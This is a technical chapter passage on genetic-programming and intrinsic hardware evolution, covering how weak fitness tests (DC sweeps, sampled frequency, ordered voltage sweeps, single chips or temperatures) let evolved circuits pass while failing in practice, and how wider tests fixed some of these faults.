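The same chapter describes a controller circuit for a small robot, which receives the position of a target as two voltages and outputs a steering command. The circuit was scored on the robot's total travel time to 72 random targets. SPICE computed a table of the circuit's settled outputs by sweeping both inputs from −4 to 4 V in steps of 0.2 V, so the total left out the circuit's own response time. This omission probably did little harm. Judging from the penalty for failing to reach a target, each of the 80 time steps lasted about 3.6 seconds, and few transistor circuits take nearly that long to settle. A controller for a much faster machine would have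 less time to settle.

### Why a settled output permits slow circuits

Earlier genetic programming work on computational circuits relied on DC sweeps, which take less computation than time-domain simulations. Mydlowec and Koza (2000), in *Use of Time-Domain Simulations in Automatic Synthesis of Computational Circuits Using GP*, warned that a DC sweep does not necessarily produce robust circuits that compute the right function over time. They instead ran several time-domain simulations per candidate and evolved circuits for squaring, square roots and multiplication, along with a lag circuit from control engineering. A slow or unreliable circuit could therefore pass a sweep, but their warning does not establish how many of the earlier circuits had these faults.

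The lag circuit shows the difficulty most plainly. The output y of a simple lag follows its input x according to

τ dy/dt + y = x

where the time constant τ sets how quickly it catches up. Once everything has settled, dy/dt is zero and the equation becomes y = x. A plain wire has the same settled output, so a DC sweep cannot distinguish a lag circuit from a wire.

For the same reason, a DC sweep cannot detect an unwanted lag in a squaring circuit. If a perfect squarer charges a capacitor through a resistor, the settled voltage on the capacitor is still exactly the square of the input, whatever the time constant. *Iterative Refinement of Computational Circuits using Genetic Programming*, a later paper by Streeter, Keane and Koza, uses two time-domain tests, which score the output while the input changes. In the first, the input rises steadily from 0 to 1 V in one second. In the second, it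 falls from 1 to 0 V over 100 seconds.

In the table, the inputs to the imaginary squarer are those two ramps and a 1 kHz sine wave, which resembles neither ramp. Squaring the sine wave should give a steady voltage plus a component at 2 kHz.

| Time constant | Error in a DC sweep | Output after the 1 s rise (should be 1 V) | Largest error in the 100 s fall | 2 kHz component that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
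| 1 s | None | 0.26 V | 19 mV | Less than 0.01% |
| 10 ms | None | 0.980 V | 0.2 mV | 0.8% |
| 1 ms | None | 0.998 V | 0.02 mV | 8% |

The one-second ramp exposes the slowest circuit at once. It barely registers the third, which would still be useless for squaring an audio signal.

### Circuits with a memory

A DC sweep can also fail to reveal that a circuit's output depends on earlier inputs. SPICE normally starts solving each step of a sweep from the previous step's solution. Suppose a circuit has a correct output for every input from 0 to 1 V, but positive feedback also gives it a second stable output, near the supply voltage, for every input above 0.3 V. A sweep upward from zero begins with the correct output and can keep finding it at every step up to 1 V. In use, a brief overload might push the circuit into the second state, where it would remain until the input fell below 0.3 V.

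A falling ramp can reveal this fault because it starts at 1 V, where both states exist. The simulation may still miss it if the calculation of the starting point finds the correct state. Circuits that researchers at Heidelberg evolved on physical chips also came to depend on the order of the test voltages.

### What two ramps cost, and what they left out

Streeter and colleagues ran each ramp for 100 time steps and added up the absolute errors, multiplying an error by 10 if the output was more than 1% off its target. Each candidate therefore needed nonlinear solutions at 200 time points, about ten times as many as a 21-point DC sweep. Their runs used populations of 20,000 and lasted 100 generations on 20 processors.

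They used successive correction. After evolving a squaring circuit, they evolved a second circuit to output the first one's error, so that adding the two outputs gave a more accurate square. They repeated this until the gain in accuracy was 5% or less.

| Function | Error of the first circuit | Error after the last correction |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 46.84 mV | 5.56 mV |
| Square root | 11.84 mV | 3.40 mV |
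| Cube | 22.31 mV | 17.06 mV |

They also applied the method to a patented cubing circuit, and the corrected version was 7.2 times as accurate. As with the other three functions, however, they tested it on the same kind of ramps they had used to score circuits during evolution.

The input rises in one second and falls over 100 seconds, so the two ramps would not expose a circuit that fails only when its input falls quickly. For example, a squarer might charge a capacitor quickly through a transistor but discharge it only through a resistor, with a time constant of 10 seconds. It would follow the one-second rise, and it would follow the 100-second fall with an error of at most 7 mV. But if the input fell from 1 V to zero in one second, the output would still be at 0.90 V when the input reached zero. Streeter and colleagues' program could hardly have built this circuit, because they allowed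 only resistors and transistors, but a program that also had capacitors could.

The fixture also made the test easier, with a source resistance of one millionth of an ohm and a load of one billion ohms. A candidate could draw as much current as it needed from the source and had to deliver almost none. A squarer with an output resistance of 1 kΩ would lose a millionth of its output in that fixture and half of it when driving a 1 kΩ load.

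In the same study, they found a different kind of failure in a warm-up experiment that evolved formulas instead of circuits. They evolved approximations to sin(x) between 0 and π/2, scoring each on its total error at 100 evenly spaced points, and again corrected each result with another run. The first five formulas became steadily more accurate, and the fifth had an average error of about 6.3 × 10⁻⁹. The sixth scored better still at the 100 points. But when they integrated its error over the whole interval in Maple, a symbolic mathematics program, they found a large spike between two of the test points and an average error 349 times the fifth formula's.

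The score at the 100 points was correct, so simulator inaccuracy did not cause the fault. They noted that the remaining error became more complicated with each round, with sharper spikes. That may be why the fault appeared only in the sixth run, because a formula that must reproduce sharp features at the test points can have others between them. Scoring a circuit at 21 voltages also leaves untested gaps between the points. Transistors respond smoothly over a few millivolts, so a very narrow spike is unlikely in a simple circuit, but several high-gain stages in a row can switch within a small fraction of a millivolt.

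### The same task in 2026

Researchers still use these functions to compare programs that evolve circuits. In *SPECS*, Gençer, Uhlich and colleagues (2026) evolved circuits that compute squares, square roots, cubes and cube roots. Their program groups similar candidates into species, so a new topology competes mainly with similar ones until later generations have had time to improve it.

The program scores each circuit in a transient simulation in which the input rises in a single 0.2-second ramp, from −250 to 250 mV, or from 0 to 500 mV for the square root. The fixture has ±15 V supplies, a 1 kΩ resistor at the input and a 1 kΩ load. The program compares the output with its target at 21 points. A point is a hit if the error is at most 5% of the largest target value, and the program multiplies larger errors by ten. A circuit succeeds if all 21 points are hits.

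Gençer and colleagues ran their program 50 times on each function, with three million simulations per run. They compared it with ACID-MGE, the strongest earlier program they considered.

| Function | SPECS runs that succeeded | ACID-MGE runs that succeeded | Average error of the best SPECS circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 100% | 84% | 0.09 mV |
| Square root | 90% | 66% | 0.18 mV |
| Cube | 92% | 84% | 0.02 mV |
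| Cube root | 100% | 22% | 1.41 mV |

These are large gains in reliability on a hard search problem, but the definition of success is looser than the lowest errors suggest. The largest square is 62.5 mV, so the tolerance is about 3.1 mV, and a circuit that always output zero would score a hit at five of the 21 points.

Using transient analysis may change very little here, although it nominally answers the complaint that Mydlowec and Koza made in 2000. The program could use only resistors and SPICE's default transistor models. Unless the user supplies other values, SPICE sets the capacitances and switching delays in its standard bipolar transistor model to zero. If Gençer and colleagues left those defaults alone, nothing in their circuits stored any charge. The circuit equation would then have no charge term, and the simulator would solve the DC equation at one moment after another, producing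 a DC sweep plotted against time.

A circuit made of such parts responds instantly in the simulator, so even a much faster ramp would reveal no delay. Revealing a delay would require transistor models with realistic capacitances. Real transistors of this type have a few picofarads at each junction, and the program could choose resistors of up to 1 GΩ. Charging 4 pF through 1 GΩ has a time constant of 4 ms. At the end of the 0.2-second ramp, this delay would put a squaring circuit's output about 5 mV behind, enough to miss the tolerance. Most circuits would have much smaller resistors in the places that affect the delay, and the delay would be proportionally shorter.

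Gençer and colleagues plot the outputs of their best circuits over time, but for the same rising ramp used for scoring. They report no test with a falling input, a faster ramp or a sine wave. One reason they kept the single ramp was to compare their success rates with those published for ACID-MGE, whose task and simulation settings they adopted exactly. They have also released the circuit files and simulation setups for their best designs, so others could rerun them with realistic transistors and other inputs.

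## Circuits evolved on programmable chips that drifted with temperature or ran at the wrong frequency

Intrinsic evolution scores candidate circuits on a real chip, so they can use physical effects that simulators usually leave out, such as stray capacitance and small differences between supposedly identical gates. Each case below used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of logic cells whose functions and connections software can change. Digital designers normally use a clock signal to synchronize these cells. Without a clock, a circuit has to get its timing from delays in the silicon, which vary with temperature and from chip to chip.

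### An oscillator at a harmonic of its target

In *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), Huelsbergen, Rietman and Slous of Bell Labs evolved circuits that switch an output line between low and high at a chosen frequency. They measured every candidate on an FPGA, and by that measurement the best circuits came very close to their targets. But they also report that these circuits did so by aliasing a harmonic (a whole-number multiple) of the target frequency.

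Aliasing can occur when a test calculates a signal's frequency from readings taken only at regular intervals. Suppose the target is 100 kHz and the test reads the output once every microsecond (1 MHz). Between readings, a 100 kHz signal moves through 0.1 of a cycle and a 1.1 MHz signal through 1.1 cycles. The extra whole cycle doesn't appear in the readings, so the two signals can give the same results. In the table, both signals start 0.05 of a cycle in, and the output is high for the first half of every cycle.

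| Time of reading | Cycles completed at 100 kHz | Cycles completed at 1.1 MHz | Reading for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 µs | 0.05 | 0.05 | High |
| 1 µs | 0.15 | 1.15 | High |
| 4 µs | 0.45 | 4.45 | High |
| 5 µs | 0.55 | 5.55 | Low |
| 9 µs | 0.95 | 9.95 | Low |
| 10 µs | 1.05 | 11.05 | High |

In general, a signal of frequency f sampled at a rate f_s has an apparent frequency of

|f − n f_s|

where n is the whole number that makes the result smallest. With sampling at 1 MHz, signals at 900 kHz, 1.1 MHz, 1.9 MHz and 2.1 MHz all appear to be at 100 kHz. They are the 9th, 11th, 19th and 21st harmonics of the target. The false matches are always harmonics when the sampling rate is itself a multiple of the target frequency.

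Fast oscillators are also much easier to build from logic gates than slow ones. The simplest kind is a ring with an odd number of inverting gates. A change has to travel round the ring twice to complete a cycle, so if each gate takes 5 ns, a 100 kHz ring needs about 1,000 gates. A 1.1 MHz ring needs about 91, and a 10.1 MHz ring, which has the same apparent frequency, needs about 10. Evolved oscillators need not be simple rings, but a search that starts from random connections is far more likely to find a short loop than a very long one.

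The readings in this example are all correct, but the frequency inferred from them is wrong because the inference assumes that nothing in the signal is faster than half the sampling rate. Sampling at 10 MHz would expose the 1.1 MHz oscillator but not the one at 10.1 MHz. A counter fast enough to register every rising edge would expose both.

Aliasing also magnifies drift. If the 1.1 MHz oscillator speeds up by 1%, its true frequency rises by 11 kHz and its apparent frequency rises from 100 to 111 kHz, an 11% change. The same 1% increase in the 10.1 MHz oscillator raises its apparent frequency from 100 to 201 kHz. An experimenter working with one chip at a steady temperature has no reason to notice this sensitivity.

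Huelsbergen and colleagues found that the frequencies of their oscillators depended on temperature and on the individual chip. They thought this counted against using evolved circuits in conventional applications, though it might be useful in computing that adapts to its surroundings. They also found that running the FPGA below its specified voltage often produced more and better solutions. An oscillator evolved this way also needs that lower voltage wherever it is used.

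### A later oscillator, with measurements

Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, measured such differences on a newer chip, the Lattice iCE40. They first hand-built an oscillator from a chain through all 96 cells in the chip's central column, then loaded the same design onto four chips of the same model in a room at 20 °C. It ran at 9.365, 9.503, 9.538 and 9.912 MHz, a spread of about 6%. On a chip 6% faster than the one it evolved on, the imaginary 1.1 MHz oscillator would run at 1.166 MHz and appear to run at 166 kHz.

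They then evolved an oscillator without a clock. A microcontroller counted the rising edges in the output for one second, and the score was

1 / |f − n|

where f is the target count and n the measured one. Counting edges avoids the sampling problem, but a total says nothing about spacing. A circuit that produced all its pulses in the first tenth of a second would get the same score as one that spread them evenly.

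The winner reached the top score of 1, which corresponds to an error of one pulse. On an oscilloscope, its output stayed high and dipped at irregular intervals, and the measured frequency differed from the target by as much as 100 Hz. Whitley and colleagues suggest that one second may be too short a test to enforce a steady rhythm, or that the very steep score may have caused the problem. Luck probably contributed too, because a count that varies by 100 from one second to the next will sometimes match the target, and a program that keeps the best of many one-second tests will tend to keep that result. Scoring the time between successive pulses would address the irregularity directly.

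The circuit also depended heavily on the particular chip and its temperature. Whitley and colleagues loaded it onto three other chips. Two produced no measurable output, and the third ran at 30 ± 5 kHz. The hand-built oscillator had changed by only 6% between chips, so a uniform difference in gate speed cannot easily explain why the evolved circuit produced no measurable output on two of them. When the researchers heated the original chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude and then the output dropped to 0 V. After they refrigerated it at 7 °C, the chip had to warm up for several minutes before the evolved behavior appeared.

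### Thompson's tone discriminator

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes the best-known circuit of this kind, a tone discriminator that Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by giving a steady 5 V for one and a steady 0 V for the other.

Thompson limited the evolving circuit to a 10 × 10 corner of a Xilinx XC6216 FPGA, with no clock and no components outside the chip. The circuit had to tell apart two square waves with periods of 1 ms and 0.1 ms, using cells that each respond within about 5 ns. The longer period is about 200,000 times the delay of a cell, and many people thought the task impossible.

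A string of 1,800 bits described each candidate. To score one, the program loaded it onto the chip and applied ten half-second tones, five of each frequency, in random order. An integrator added up the output voltage over each tone. Apart from a constant factor, the score was

|k₁ × (sum of readings at 1 kHz) − k₂ × (sum of readings at 10 kHz)|

The absolute value let the circuit go high for either tone. The constants k₁ and k₂ differ by 0.7% to correct for a small difference in how the integrator measured the two square waves. With equal constants, a circuit that copied its input to its output received a little credit, and the search got stuck on such circuits. Thompson had also tried scoring only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logic 0 and 1, but those runs failed because partial progress did not raise the score.

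He used a population of 50 for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks at five seconds per test. The best circuit in the first generation gave a constant 5 V whatever the input. By generation 2,800 the output was nearly right but flickered rapidly during the 10 kHz tone, and occasional spikes remained at generation 3,500. Evolution was slow to remove them because the score used the average output over each tone, and a 10 µs drop to 0 V during a half-second tone changes that average by only 0.002%. The last spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100, and from then on the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

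Thompson next set the outputs of as many cells as he could to constant values without harming the circuit's performance. Only 32 cells had to stay active. A few of those had no connection through which they could influence the output, yet holding them constant caused spurious pulses or delays, and in one case degraded the circuit severely. He suggested that they acted through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

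### Other temperatures and other silicon

During evolution, the chip's case temperature was about 31 °C, plus or minus 5 °C. At that temperature, the finished circuit had a good margin. It gave a steady 5 V for any square wave above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 V for any below 1.6 kHz. At frequencies in between, it switched rapidly between the two voltages.

Thompson warmed the chip with a 60 W light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening.

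| Case temperature | Output at 10 kHz | Output at 1 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| 23.5 °C | Steady 5 V | Brief pulses to 5 V |
| 31.2 °C | Steady 5 V | Steady 0 V |
| 43.0 °C | Brief pulses to 0 V | Steady 0 V |

The circuit worked perfectly over the 10 °C range that the population had experienced, and Thompson thought it unreasonable to expect more. Ordinary temperature changes in the laboratory had in effect become part of the test. Scoring circuits at a single temperature gives even less protection against drift. Tech Briefs describes an AND gate evolved for 27 °C whose spurious response grew as the temperature rose to 180 °C.

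When Thompson loaded the final population into a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip, the best circuit lost about 7% of its score. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations, about seven hours at five seconds per test, restored perfect performance. When the new population was moved back to the old region, its best circuit also lost some of its score, while a different member worked perfectly. The circuit also did worse on a different chip of the same model. Further evolution could adapt it to each new chip, but a manufacturer would have to repeat the process for every unit.

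### How the circuit distinguished the tones

Thompson and Paul Layzell later spent months working out how the circuit operated. Probing it was difficult because routing an internal signal to an outside pin sometimes changed the circuit's behavior or stopped it working.

They began by treating the cells as ordinary logic gates. When the input is high, it forces the gates in most of the feedback loops to fixed values, just as a 0 at one input of an AND gate fixes the output at 0 regardless of the other input. Those loops stop changing within 20 ns, and the remaining loop, which holds the output, also stays constant. So nothing in the circuit changes for almost all of each high half-cycle, which lasts 500 µs at 1 kHz and 50 µs at 10 kHz. Yet within 200 ns after the input falls, the output takes the correct value for the length of the pulse that just ended.

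Thompson and Layzell searched for hidden activity during the pulse, but power consumption fell to its resting level, and a detector they designed for very short pulses found none circulating in the loops. A digital simulation failed to tell the tones apart, as did a copy built from separate chips. They worked out the later steps: a small difference left by the pulse changes how some loops oscillate in the first 100 ns afterward, and other parts of the circuit turn that into a steady output. The unconnected cells lie beside, or on, the paths where the exact delay matters most. The origin of the small difference remained unknown, though one guess was a stray capacitance that slowly charges or discharges during the pulse.

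The temperature results fit that guess fairly well, though they don't identify the mechanism. Warming the chip by 11.8 °C moved the lower limit for a steady 5 V from 4.5 kHz to above 10 kHz, a change of at least 7% per degree. A logic gate's delay normally changes by well under 1% per degree, and gates usually slow down when warm, which would move the limit the other way. Leakage currents in silicon roughly double every 10 °C, or rise about 7% per degree, and a larger leakage current would charge or discharge a stray capacitance faster.

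The analysis also showed that the circuit responds to the length of a single high pulse and ignores the low period that follows, a property nobody had tested. The two were equal in all of Thompson's test tones, so each pulse length corresponded to one frequency. A 1 kHz wave that is high for only 50 µs of each cycle should therefore produce the output for 10 kHz. Adding such waves to the test would have revealed this, but to pass, the circuit would have needed to time the low periods as well.

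### Brief tests and long-term behavior

Thompson and Layzell argued that the brief tests used in evolutionary runs miss two kinds of long-term fault. The first arises when conditions change as a chip warms up or ages. In the second, a circuit operates normally for a long time, then suddenly switches to another mode without any outside cause, perhaps permanently. A five-second test will almost never catch such a switch.

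Testing every candidate for much longer is impractical. Thompson's run scored about 250,000 candidates, and testing each for 24 hours on a single chip would take more than 680 years. Testing only the winner for a day is easy, but a circuit that runs for a day without a fault could still fail in its second week.

Thompson and Layzell proposed that analyzing the finished circuit could help assess whether it would misbehave over long periods. In the tone discriminator, every high half-cycle of the input returns the circuit to the same stable logic state, so an internal disturbance could build up over hours only if it survived thousands of resets per second. They concluded that such long-term misbehavior was highly unlikely, even though they could not explain the circuit's timing.

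The argument is good for faults that arise from the circuit's own activity. It is weaker when the input stays low for a long time, because no reset occurs and some of the loops can keep oscillating. It also gives little assurance about aging, since an unidentified capacitance or leakage current could change over the years, and the margin between the two tones would change with it.

### Scoring on several chips at once

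More thorough testing of the same circuit could have dealt with some of these faults. The spikes were incidental to how the discriminator worked, and evolution eventually removed them without replacing the rest of the design. The temperature drift, however, came from the circuit's only means of measuring time. If the score had depended on stability over a wide temperature range, evolution would have had to find another way to measure time or a way to compensate for the drift.

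Thompson planned to test each candidate on about ten FPGAs from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. The chips could work in parallel, so each test would take no longer than before. He returned to the problem in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998) and named his apparatus the Evolvatron.

In *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, Thompson and Layzell (2000) used four chips, and the task was again to distinguish 1 kHz from 10 kHz with 100 cells of an XC6216. Silva and Floriano (2009) describe the experiment in detail in *Aplicação de algoritmos evolutivos em circuitos eletrônicos*. The chips differed in manufacturer, temperature and power supply, and each used a different region of its array. Circuit designers call an extreme combination of such conditions a corner, and a simulator can cover corners by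 repeating its analyses at each one.

The program scored each candidate on all four chips and kept only the lowest result. Under this rule, a circuit that scores 0.7 on every chip beats one that scores 1.0 on three chips and zero on the fourth, even though the second circuit has a higher average, 0.75.

Thompson and Layzell also changed the score to deal with spikes. For each chip it was

E = (1/2T) |sum of readings at 1 kHz − sum of readings at 10 kHz| − P

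where T is the number of tones. P is a penalty that grows with every high-to-low transition after the first during a tone, up to a cap, and its weight started at zero. A 10 µs spike that hardly affected an average could now cost as much as a long one.

The resulting circuit worked on all four chips. Silva and Floriano report that it ran for 24 hours without an unwanted transition and still worked at −50 °C, more than 70 °C below the temperature at which the first discriminator began to make errors. It reacted more slowly than the first circuit, taking a few cycles of the input to change its output instead of half a cycle. At 1 kHz, a few cycles last a few milliseconds, a small part of a test tone of about 100 ms, so a faster response would have improved the score only slightly.

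Besides widening the test, Thompson and Layzell supplied a 6 MHz clock signal from an external crystal, which the circuit could use or ignore. A crystal's frequency changes very little with temperature, and at 6 MHz the high half of a 1 kHz wave lasts 3,000 clock cycles and that of a 10 kHz wave lasts 300. The evolved circuit used the clock, and its core was an oscillation in just three cells that changed state an odd or an even number of times depending on the input frequency. The first discriminator had no such reference, so evolution with the wider test alone might not have found anything as stable. The clock alone might not have been enough either, since a circuit relying on stray capacitance would have scored just as well on one chip at one temperature. Separating the two effects would take one run with the clock and a single chip, and another with four chips and no clock.

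Unlike its predecessor, the new circuit also worked in an ordinary digital simulation with no fine-tuning of the simulator's settings, which is good evidence that it did not rely on the peculiarities of one chip. On a 233 MHz Pentium, the simulation ran more than 60,000 times slower than the real circuit, so a single 100 ms tone took well over an hour and a half. This was far too slow for scoring candidates, but the simulation could still be used to check the final circuit. It showed a possible timing error in only one cell, where a signal fed back from the circuit could change too close to a tick of the clock.

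## Heidelberg circuits that used the order of the test voltages

Thompson and Layzell widened their test and supplied a clock in the same experiment, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. Langeheine, Meier and Schemmel of Heidelberg University made a cleaner comparison, on a chip built there for analog circuits. *Intrinsic Evolution of Quasi DC Solutions for Transistor Level Analog Electronic Circuits* (2002) reports that they evolved logic gates under three test schemes. The chip, the search program and the number of readings stayed the same, and only the way the program presented the test voltages changed.

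### Three ways to present 512 voltage pairs

The Heidelberg chip is an FPTA with 256 cells in a 16 × 16 grid. Each cell provides one transistor, either NMOS, which conducts when its control voltage is high, or PMOS, which conducts when it is low. The two types alternate in a checkerboard pattern. Software sets the transistor's width and length and connects its three terminals to the cell's edges, the 5 V supply or ground. Six more switches carry signals through the cell. For the logic gates, the program could use only a 5 × 5 corner of the grid and ran a population of 50 for 5,000 generations.

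Each run was meant to evolve a NAND, NOR, AND, OR or XOR gate. An input below 2 V counted as low and one above 3 V as high, and the program skipped inputs in between. The target output was exactly 0 V or 5 V. To pass, a gate had to turn a 1 V difference in input voltage into a 5 V difference in output voltage, so it had to amplify, which tests at only 0 V and 5 V would not have required.

For each candidate, the program held one input at eight voltages in turn and applied 64 voltages to the other at each of them. That made 512 pairs, and the score was the root-mean-square error in millivolts:

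error = 1000 × √( Σ (V_target − V_output)² / 512 )

A gate that always gives the opposite of the right answer has an error of 5,000 mV. A gate that gives 511 perfect readings and one completely wrong reading has an error of 5,000/√512, or about 221 mV.

Langeheine and colleagues ran 90 evolutions for each gate, 30 under each scheme.

| Runs | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | Held at each of eight voltages | Swept upward from 0 to 5 V |
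| 31–60 | Held at each of eight voltages | 64 random voltages |
| 61–90 | Held or random, by chance for each candidate | The other role |

The Heidelberg researchers called the resulting circuits "quasi DC". A true DC test would wait indefinitely before each reading, while theirs took less than 15 µs per reading on average. If a circuit has memory that lasts longer than that, one reading can affect the next.

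### How a circuit can depend on the order

A NOR gate's output should be high only when both inputs are low. In an imaginary faulty gate with the first input held low, the output falls correctly when the second input rises above 3 V, but then stays low until that input drops below 0.3 V. An upward sweep of the second input starts at 0 V, which resets the gate, so every reading up to 5 V is correct. A downward sweep starts at 5 V, so the output stays low through most of the range where it should be high.

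| Order of the second input | Completely wrong readings | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Upward sweep | 0 of 512 | 0 mV |
| Downward sweep | 108 of 512 | About 2,300 mV |
| Random | About 95 of 512 | About 2,150 mV |

A circuit could even pass the upward sweep by acting as a timer, while barely responding to the second input's voltage. That input always goes from low to high after 32 of the 64 readings, a little under half a millisecond into the sweep. The sudden drop from 5 V to 0 V between sweeps might discharge a small capacitance, which then charges slowly. If it reaches the switching voltage after half a millisecond, the output changes at the right moment.

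Random voltages remove both shortcuts, since neither the previous reading nor the elapsed time predicts the next input. The test needs no extra readings, but it also becomes harder because the output often has to settle after a large jump. Successive random voltages differ by nearly 2 V on average, while most steps in the sweep are about 65 mV.

### Thirteen results for each finished gate

Langeheine and colleagues then tested the winner of every run in ways that the run might not have covered. They swept one input upward, swept it downward and set it at random, then swapped the roles of the two inputs and repeated the tests. They did the same on a second chip in a different computer. This made 12 tests, each averaged over 100 measurements. Together with the error from the last generation, they gave 13 results per gate.

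For the NOR gate, they averaged the results over the 30 runs of each scheme. The circuits evolved on an upward sweep had a low average error on that sweep, but their average errors in the other conditions were so high that most of the circuits must have been useless there. When the program used random voltages and also swapped the inputs' roles, the average error was almost the same in all 12 later tests. With random voltages but fixed roles, the gates did better when the test held constant the same input as during evolution.

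The researchers concluded that the circuits evolved with voltage sweeps relied on the order of the voltages, but they did not work out how any one circuit did so. Slowness alone is unlikely to explain the failures, because a slow gate would lag about as much on a downward sweep as on an upward one, and these gates failed on the downward sweep too.

The averages hide some good circuits. Langeheine and colleagues also counted the gates whose error stayed below 140 mV in all 13 results, a limit that leaves no room for even one completely wrong reading. Some of the gates evolved on an upward sweep met it. For each gate type, they then picked the circuit with the smallest worst-case error:

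| Gate | Run | Scheme it evolved under | Error on an upward sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAND | 9 | Upward sweep | 37 mV |
| AND | 86 | Random, roles exchanged | 61 mV |
| NOR | 48 | Random | 62 mV |
| OR | 34 | Random | 82 mV |
| XOR | 13 | Upward sweep | 470 mV |

The best NAND gate of all 90 runs therefore came from the weakest test. The upward sweep does not penalize a gate that works without relying on the order of the voltages, and NAND is one of the easiest gates to build. The textbook version needs four transistors, compared with ten for XOR. Evolution can therefore find a sound NAND design by chance, but an experimenter who looked only at the scores could not tell it from the others. None of the 90 XOR runs produced a working gate.

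In a later survey, *Intrinsic Evolution of Analog Electronic Circuits Using a CMOS FPTA Chip*, Langeheine, Meier and Schemmel (2003) described random order as both necessary and sufficient to stop evolution from exploiting time patterns in the test. Run 9 shows that random order is not necessary in every run, but using it is good advice for anyone who wants most runs to succeed. They also warned that random order cannot rule out instabilities slower than the test.

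### What the gate tests still left out

Even the random schemes held one input constant for 64 readings at a time, so that input changed only seven times in a whole test. The two inputs rarely changed at the same time, and covering those cases properly would take something like JPL's test of all input transitions.

The score barely measured speed and left out power consumption. The 2003 survey reports that a simple inverter made from the chip's fastest transistors has a delay of about 8 ns, so a gate could be more than a thousand times slower and still settle within 15 µs. Langeheine and colleagues compared their gates with simulated textbook designs and found that the best NAND, NOR and AND gates matched them on DC behavior, but noted that the textbook gates have many other useful properties that no test had covered.

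The evolved NAND and NOR gates switched more sharply than the textbook ones. The researchers suspected that the target was stricter than a usable gate needs, and that this might have misdirected the search and reduced the number of good results.

In a second set of experiments, the target output for the evolved circuits was a smooth bell curve, 4 V at an input of 2.5 V and about 1 V at either end. The tests used 512 random voltages, and the best circuit had an error of only 70 mV. But the measured curves looked like several pieces joined together. The error formula adds up distances from the target and does not include slope, so a kink adds little error as long as the curve stays close. The slope is the gain for a small signal added to the input, so that gain would change abruptly at each kink.

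### Gates that worked on three chips and failed in simulation

In *Evolution of Transistor Circuits* (2006), a doctoral thesis from the same group, Trefzer evolved the gates again with a wider test. The program applied the voltages in random order, scored each candidate with its inputs both ways round, and attached a load capacitance that varied at random during evolution. The best circuit from every run performed equally well on three different chips.

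Trefzer then simulated the circuits in SPICE, and between 50% and 70% of them failed, depending on the gate. The three chips had the same layout and the same switches, so moving a circuit between them tested only its sensitivity to manufacturing differences. A circuit could depend on the switches themselves and still pass on all three.

The simulations had three levels of detail. Level 1 treated each cell as a plain transistor, level 2 added the average resistance of the closed switches, and level 3 included all of the chip's configuration circuitry. Trefzer used level 2 for the gates because level 1 had generally failed in early trials. One circuit behaved like a comparator (a circuit that reports which of two voltages is higher) on the chip and in the level 2 simulation, but at level 1 it was only an inverter.

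Some failures came from transistor gates that had no connection to a signal, which can hold charge left over from an earlier configuration of the chip. Trefzer had already designed a search program, the Turtle GA, to reduce this problem. It draws and erases wires step by step, like the "turtle" in a drawing language, until no wire has an unconnected end. The program prevented most loose ends, but it could still connect two transistor gates only to each other.

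The other main cause was that many circuits joined their two input signals directly, through switches, before either signal reached a transistor. *A Modular Framework for the Evolution of Circuits*, by Trefzer, Langeheine and colleagues, gives the average resistance of a closed switch as about 330 Ω. If, for example, two such switches connect an input at 5 V to one at 0 V, the first source must supply about 7.6 mA. The amplifiers driving the chip's inputs were strong enough to hold their voltages, but a small logic gate would have trouble doing so. Trefzer warned that even evolved gates that worked in simulation could cause problems inside a larger circuit, because the simulated sources were strong too. Testing the candidates with weaker sources would have exposed the fault, but for his next experiments Trefzer prevented it by restricting the wiring.

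### Twelve scores for an operational amplifier

The group next evolved op-amps, which have to meet many more requirements than a logic gate. *Operational Amplifiers* (Trefzer, Langeheine and colleagues, 2005) describes evolving them on the chip under several objectives at once, and Trefzer's thesis gives the full account. The program could use a 9 × 9 area. It had to connect the two inputs to the gates of two equal transistors, so it could no longer join the input signals. Trefzer ran 50 evolutions with NMOS input transistors and 50 with PMOS ones.

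Spare cells on the chip formed the test fixture, which again included a variable load capacitance. In some tests the amplifier had no feedback, and in others Trefzer connected it as a voltage follower.

| Test | Connection | Input | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No feedback | 900 voltage pairs in random order | Distance of the output from the correct supply voltage |
| 2 | Follower | Steps from 0 to 5 V, 5 to 0 V, 0 to 3 V and 3 to 2 V | Slew rate, settling time, error from the target |
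| 3 | Follower | Sine wave at 20 kHz | Phase shift, deviation from the input wave |
| 4 | Follower | Sine waves at 5, 50 and 500 kHz | Signal strength, harmonic distortion |
| 5 | No feedback | Nine ordered sweeps of 100 voltages | Distance from the correct supply voltage, offset, variation in offset |
| None | | | Number of transistors |

Slew rate is the speed at which the output can change. The program calculated it from the middle of each step:

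slew rate = (V₉₀ − V₁₀) / (t₉₀ − t₁₀)

where t₁₀ and t₉₀ are the times at which the output has covered 10% and 90% of the step. Settling time came from how long the output took to stay within 0.5, 0.25 and 0.05 V of its target. The offset was the difference between the two input voltages at the point where the output crossed 2.5 V.

Tests 1 and 5 address the problem seen with the gates, where circuits used the order of the test voltages. They check nearly the same behavior, test 1 in random order and test 5 in sequence, so a circuit that depended on the sequence would do badly on test 1.

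### How the program kept different trade-offs

Koza's group combined sixteen requirements for an amplifier into one weighted sum. Trefzer kept the twelve scores separate, and the program sorted candidates into successive Pareto fronts. It found the front of the whole pool, set those circuits aside, and repeated the process on the rest until it had sorted every circuit.

Each generation's pool held 100 survivors and 100 new circuits, and only 100 could stay. The first front could fill at most 50 places, the second 25, the third 12, and so on. Any places that one front left empty passed to the next. This quota kept some inferior circuits, each of which might have one good part that recombination could use.

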